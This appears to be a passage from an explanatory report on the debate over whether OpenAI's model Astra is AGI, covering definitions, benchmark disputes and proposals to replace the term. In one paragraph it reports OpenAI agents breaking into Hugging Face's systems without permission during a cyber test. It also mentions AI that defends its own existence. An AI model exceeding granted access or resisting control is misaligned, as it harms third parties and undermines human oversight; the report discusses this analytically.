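The "not met" for Bach rests on his general remark about today's machines, because outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. The verdict for the Standard harness is firmer, but ARC Prize believes only that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, not that any system which did so would be AGI. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the games with OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

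The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon don't appear in the table because neither has a mark for AGI.

Astra meets the two least demanding definitions, but older models met them first. Any case that AGI arrived with Astra would therefore have to rest on one of the stricter definitions, and nobody has published the tests that those require.

A claim that a system is AGI is much easier to refute under a definition that uses "any" or "every" than under one that uses "most". One human skill that Astra couldn't learn would be enough to show that it doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition, but it could fail at hundreds of tasks and still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Critics who collect examples of silly mistakes are therefore producing good evidence that Astra doesn't meet the strictest definitions, but very little evidence that it doesn't meet the charter's.

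### Where they disagree about the facts

One factual dispute is over Astra's reliability, and the published figures don't settle it. OpenAI reports that Astra hallucinated in 4.2 per cent of cases on an internal test, compared with 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found rates of 51 and 92 per cent for the two models on its own knowledge test. Its rates are higher partly because it considers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and counts how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Both tests show a clear improvement, but Astra is still likely to make many confident mistakes at the edge of its knowledge.

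OpenAI's figure is also hard to check. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the company had published hardly any details of the test, not even the number of questions. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five numbers in its launch post after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. The company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to distrust small differences between models.

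A second dispute is about how well Astra handles messy work. 吴 interprets Astra's scores as showing that it matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when a process is long and the goal is vague. The gap between its FrontierMath and AutomationBench scores fits this interpretation, but without human scores on AutomationBench, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

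Artificial Analysis also found mixed results. On its test of long knowledge-work tasks, Astra gained about 80 Elo points over its predecessor, which means winning roughly 61 per cent of direct comparisons. On another test, which weights tasks by their economic value, it lost about the same amount. Even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. One workplace's assessment of a later model isn't enough to rate GPT-6 Astra "not met" against the charter, but it makes Brockman's description of the floor look premature.

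People also disagree about whether Astra can learn over weeks or months, and there is hardly any evidence either way. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the rules. Huxiu objects that it discarded the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in the next task. OpenAI's programming tool Codex now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. That should help it remember a long project, but it could remember why a repair failed without becoming a better programmer. A tester could check for improvement by giving Astra a hundred related jobs in a row, with and without its notes, and seeing whether the last twenty went better than the first twenty.

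It is also unclear how much of the September result is due to Astra itself. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. The comparison is of little use if the harness supplied strategies for the games. If it did not, a model that nobody hailed as AGI already had much the same ability in July.

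### Where they disagree about the word

People would still disagree about other parts of the argument even if they agreed on every test result. The clearest example is from December 2025, before Astra, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, said that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

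LeCun supported his claim with arithmetic. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals to the brain. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to every possible signal, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Describing each with 32 bits takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. This is a tiny fraction of the number of tasks, so almost all of them are beyond any human brain.

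The calculation is sound, but nearly all of those tasks are random assignments of yes and no that nobody would want to perform. Hassabis meant that a brain can learn a very wide range of things, given enough time, memory and data, not that people can do those tasks. His examples of what brains have invented included chess and aeroplanes. LeCun then said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level".

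LeCun's factual disagreement with OpenAI is about methods. He thinks that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works, and he often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. He could accept a machine that learned new physical skills that quickly as evidence, though he still wouldn't call it general. He has founded a company to build systems on a different principle, so he has both money and his reputation at stake.

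Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks Astra hasn't achieved AGI on the public evidence, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. She told Information Age that the charter's definition depends on what a society chooses to pay for, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools. But her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, without a stable definition, the evidence can't show whether Astra is AGI.

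Huxiu argues that the dispute itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end the debate. That doesn't follow, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach use different criteria and could agree about everything a machine did but still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Even Brockman and Walsh may disagree less than their statements suggest. Walsh expects Astra to fail at things that an eight-year-old finds trivial. Brockman said in the spring that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks, and that the AGI he expected would be jagged too. If someone finds such a task, Walsh will win his bet, but Brockman won't have to retract anything he said.

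## Proposals to drop, replace or govern the term

Because people can't agree on what "AGI" means, some critics want to stop using the term. Others keep it but deny that AGI will be an event, or want to hold accountable whoever decides what counts as AGI. AI companies already base many of their safety rules on narrower terms.

### Dropping the word

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. This did little harm in the early 2000s, when AI systems did single jobs such as filtering spam and the term referred to something far off. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met most definitions at about the same time. But its abilities are uneven, so today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Astra fits her description, since it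 meets Agüera y Arcas's criterion for AGI but not Bach's.

Toner thinks people who say AGI will change everything should name the change they expect and its cause. For example, AI that does all AI research by itself could lead to very rapid progress, and AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI that secures its own energy and chips would no longer depend on humans, and conscious AI would have moral claims on humans. A forum post, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, adds that specific terms make it easier to prove a forecast wrong.

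Toner suggests that people who only want to say AI still has a long way to go use "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She recommends the term because superintelligence is still far from anything that exists, as AGI was twenty years ago. The term may lose that advantage. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", so some people will now take the word to mean products already on sale.

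Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object mainly to AGI as a goal. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
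| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no result could refute | Treating a model's ability to link objects with their setting as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money decides which goals researchers adopt | Chasing top scores on popular benchmarks |
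| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a system's generality to postpone hard decisions | Eight different meanings of "general" in machine learning |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say | The reported $100 billion profit threshold for AGI |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a greater variety of them and involving a wider group of people in choosing them. This could mean dividing computing power among several approaches instead of using most of it for AGI.

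They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They concede that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind largely avoided the illusion of consensus by setting out the disagreements openly. But they think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that even a careful definition will feed hype. The reception of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score supports their view. Chollet's definition is one of the most careful, yet many reports of the score compared results from two different harnesses.

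Dropping AGI as a goal may not remove the traps. SWE-bench Pro tests only programming, but developers still competed for its top score, and OpenAI found that roughly 30 per cent of its public tasks were broken. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field needs one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says its mission is to make AGI benefit everyone.

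AGI was also once a neglected goal of the kind they would want to protect. The writer Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, writes that Goertzel wanted the term partly to organise a small community of researchers and set their work apart from narrow AI. A field with many goals could still include AGI, as long as it didn't take most of the funding.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes a more political objection, that the term's vagueness helps technology executives attract billions in investment and public spending while avoiding accountability. But executives can drop the term without becoming more accountable. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called AGI milestones "kind of senseless" on an earnings call. He said he would rather ask whether AI does useful work and makes a profit, but TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* points out that scams are also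 profitable.

### Is AGI an event at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in May 2025 that even a widely accepted announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. Their essay, AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, makes the case roughly as follows:

1. A real milestone is obvious when it happens and has immediate effects, as the atomic bomb did.
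2. AI has no such observable threshold. Whether a system outperforms people at most paid work depends on laws and workplaces as well as on the system. Researchers can't easily check whether it understands things as people do, and developers can build systems that pass tests without being useful.
3. AI changes the economy only as organisations adopt it. They need suitable products, trained staff and new rules, and with electricity and computers this took decades.
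4. The danger from an AI system depends on how much power it has to act in the world, and people decide how much to give it.
5. AI that helps with AI research won't necessarily cause runaway progress, because research also depends on computing power, money and data from the real world.

A laboratory test can't establish that AI outperforms people at their jobs, because doing a job can also depend on what society allows. For example, a system can't replace a medical researcher, no matter how able it is, if society won't let it run large experiments on patients.

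The claim about slow adoption comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI's effects will take decades, not that they will be small, since they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon would reject the last step, that bottlenecks will hold research back. They might also doubt that adoption will be slow, if better AI could learn new jobs with little practice. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn how to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can spread. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked him whether it could instead transfer what it had learned in fields with plenty of data.

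The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Agents at OpenAI complete many more real research tasks without help than they did in March 2026, but they still fail or need help on most of the longer ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and they want early warning if it starts to. They say definitions of AGI wouldn't provide this, because a system could count as AGI without being able to run AI research, or could run AI research without counting as AGI. Someone who expects runaway progress could therefore agree with them that AGI is the wrong milestone and watch for the automation of AI research instead.

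Their claim that people decide how much power AI has looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call the break-in the most notable of a series of incidents, although they consider warnings of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious. Hugging Face had not given the agents access. They gained it through their skill at hacking, so a system's abilities can increase its power whether or not the system is AGI.

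Narayanan and Kapoor also went too far in saying that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote, Microsoft could still have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology after such a declaration, though this would have resulted from the companies' contract rather than from any sudden change in what the technology did.

### Who gets to rule on AGI?

Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a Mexican university, doesn't propose another definition. In June 2026 he published a framework for judging how well existing definitions would work in a public ruling on whether a system is AGI. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five points:

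- whether independent testers could apply it and get the same result;
- whether it requires breadth, with no option to pick favourable tasks afterwards;
- whether it states if the system must act on its own;
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

He doesn't combine the ratings into a total. He then tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks:

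| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Certifies the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence that AI is replacing labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
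| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

He also considered the view that AGI can't have a single definition, which sets no threshold and so gives no verdict.

Only the performance definition supported the claim. The AGI Score also uses a well-educated adult for comparison, but requires the system to match that adult across all ten abilities. The claim sounds convincing partly because it refers to a demanding standard but rests on an easier test. Without calling the claim false, Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can rule on it publicly until someone settles the definition, the tasks, the comparison group and the certification procedure.

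He assembled the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, so it isn't the one OpenAI's president made about Astra. The evidence is from the same period. His verdict under Chollet's definition relies on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The best models have since passed 90 per cent, so this verdict should be reassessed.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself. He says this makes his results plausible but doesn't validate them, and that nobody has tested whether other scorers would agree. He rates the AGI Score "high" for testability because human psychological tests have standard procedures, but it leaves testers so much freedom that another scorer could reasonably rate it "partial".

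The other half of the framework, an audit without ratings, is probably more useful. It covers who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The last point matters in practice because OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract's terms on AGI as they liked, but a government that had borrowed their definition for a law would have had no say.

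Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that import their definitions. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.1 per cent of global AI investment, although they produce 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output. He wants governments to have the expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse a revision. He doesn't want every country to write its own, since shared definitions help countries compare systems and coordinate rules. This is sensible advice, but a government would still have to decide which definition to adopt.

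### Naming the ability instead

Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for formal rulings. He accepts that a definition meant to trigger protective action early may have to allow more false alarms. To trigger such early action, companies and researchers increasingly name specific abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues list six other kinds of AI alongside AGI and say that some could arrive before it. Pandemic AI could create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and cyberwarfare AI could attack power grids or financial systems. Self-sustaining AI could acquire resources and defend its own existence. Recursive AI could do all AI research and development without people. The other two are superintelligence and replacement AI, which could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers.

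AI that can run AI research and AI that can replace workers might arrive years apart, so it is useful to separate them. A system could be able to design its own successor on a computer but unable to do physical work such as installing a kitchen.

The journalist Garrison Lovely proposes replacing "AGI" with a single term, "Obsoleting Machine", in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Such a machine would produce labour and could do a job from start to finish indefinitely. He points out that automating 99.9 per cent of a process can be very different from automating all of it. His term makes work the criterion, but anyone applying it would still have to decide which jobs count and how reliably the machine must do them, as with the definition in OpenAI's charter.

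OpenAI and Anthropic tie their safeguards to thresholds for particular abilities, including those relevant to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Two days later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", but this statement had no comparable effect on access to the company's models.

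Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Narrower terms make a company's claims easier to check, but they don't ensure that the checking is independent. Even with a specific threshold, someone has to decide how much help is too much, and Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both make this decision internally. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, advised by an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and says it aims for independent outside review.

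### What a general word is still good for

Separate thresholds can miss dangers that arise only when a system combines several abilities. For example, a hypothetical model that scores just below the limits for hacking, persuasion and unsupervised work might still steal a password, talk an employee into approving a payment and keep the fraud going for weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that mental abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. They weren't discussing safety thresholds, but the same reasoning applies.

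This is a strong argument for testing abilities together but a weaker one for keeping the word AGI. A tester could ask the model to carry out the whole fraud in a simulation, and "self-sustaining AI" already names a combination of abilities. A broad measure helps most with combinations that nobody has thought to test. For instance, Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profile could show that a system's last major weakness had disappeared, which would be a good reason to look for new dangers.

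The public also needs a name for what these companies are trying to build. *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (September 2026), a glossary for worried readers from the news site Zeteo, lists AGI first but warns that the term has no single definition. Voters who want the government to fund or stop the project can't easily campaign about a list of thresholds. If specialists abandon the word, politicians and companies will choose another, and Trump's "super intelligence" is no clearer. Sinha argues that the language people use for AI can misdirect public concern and derail policy, which is a reason to explain the term carefully whenever it comes up.

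AGI can still name a goal, because people can argue about whether to pursue a goal without agreeing on when someone has achieved it. But a law or contract has to identify that moment. If a law took effect "when AGI exists", a court would have to decide whether it exists, a question that OpenAI and Microsoft apparently removed from their agreement.
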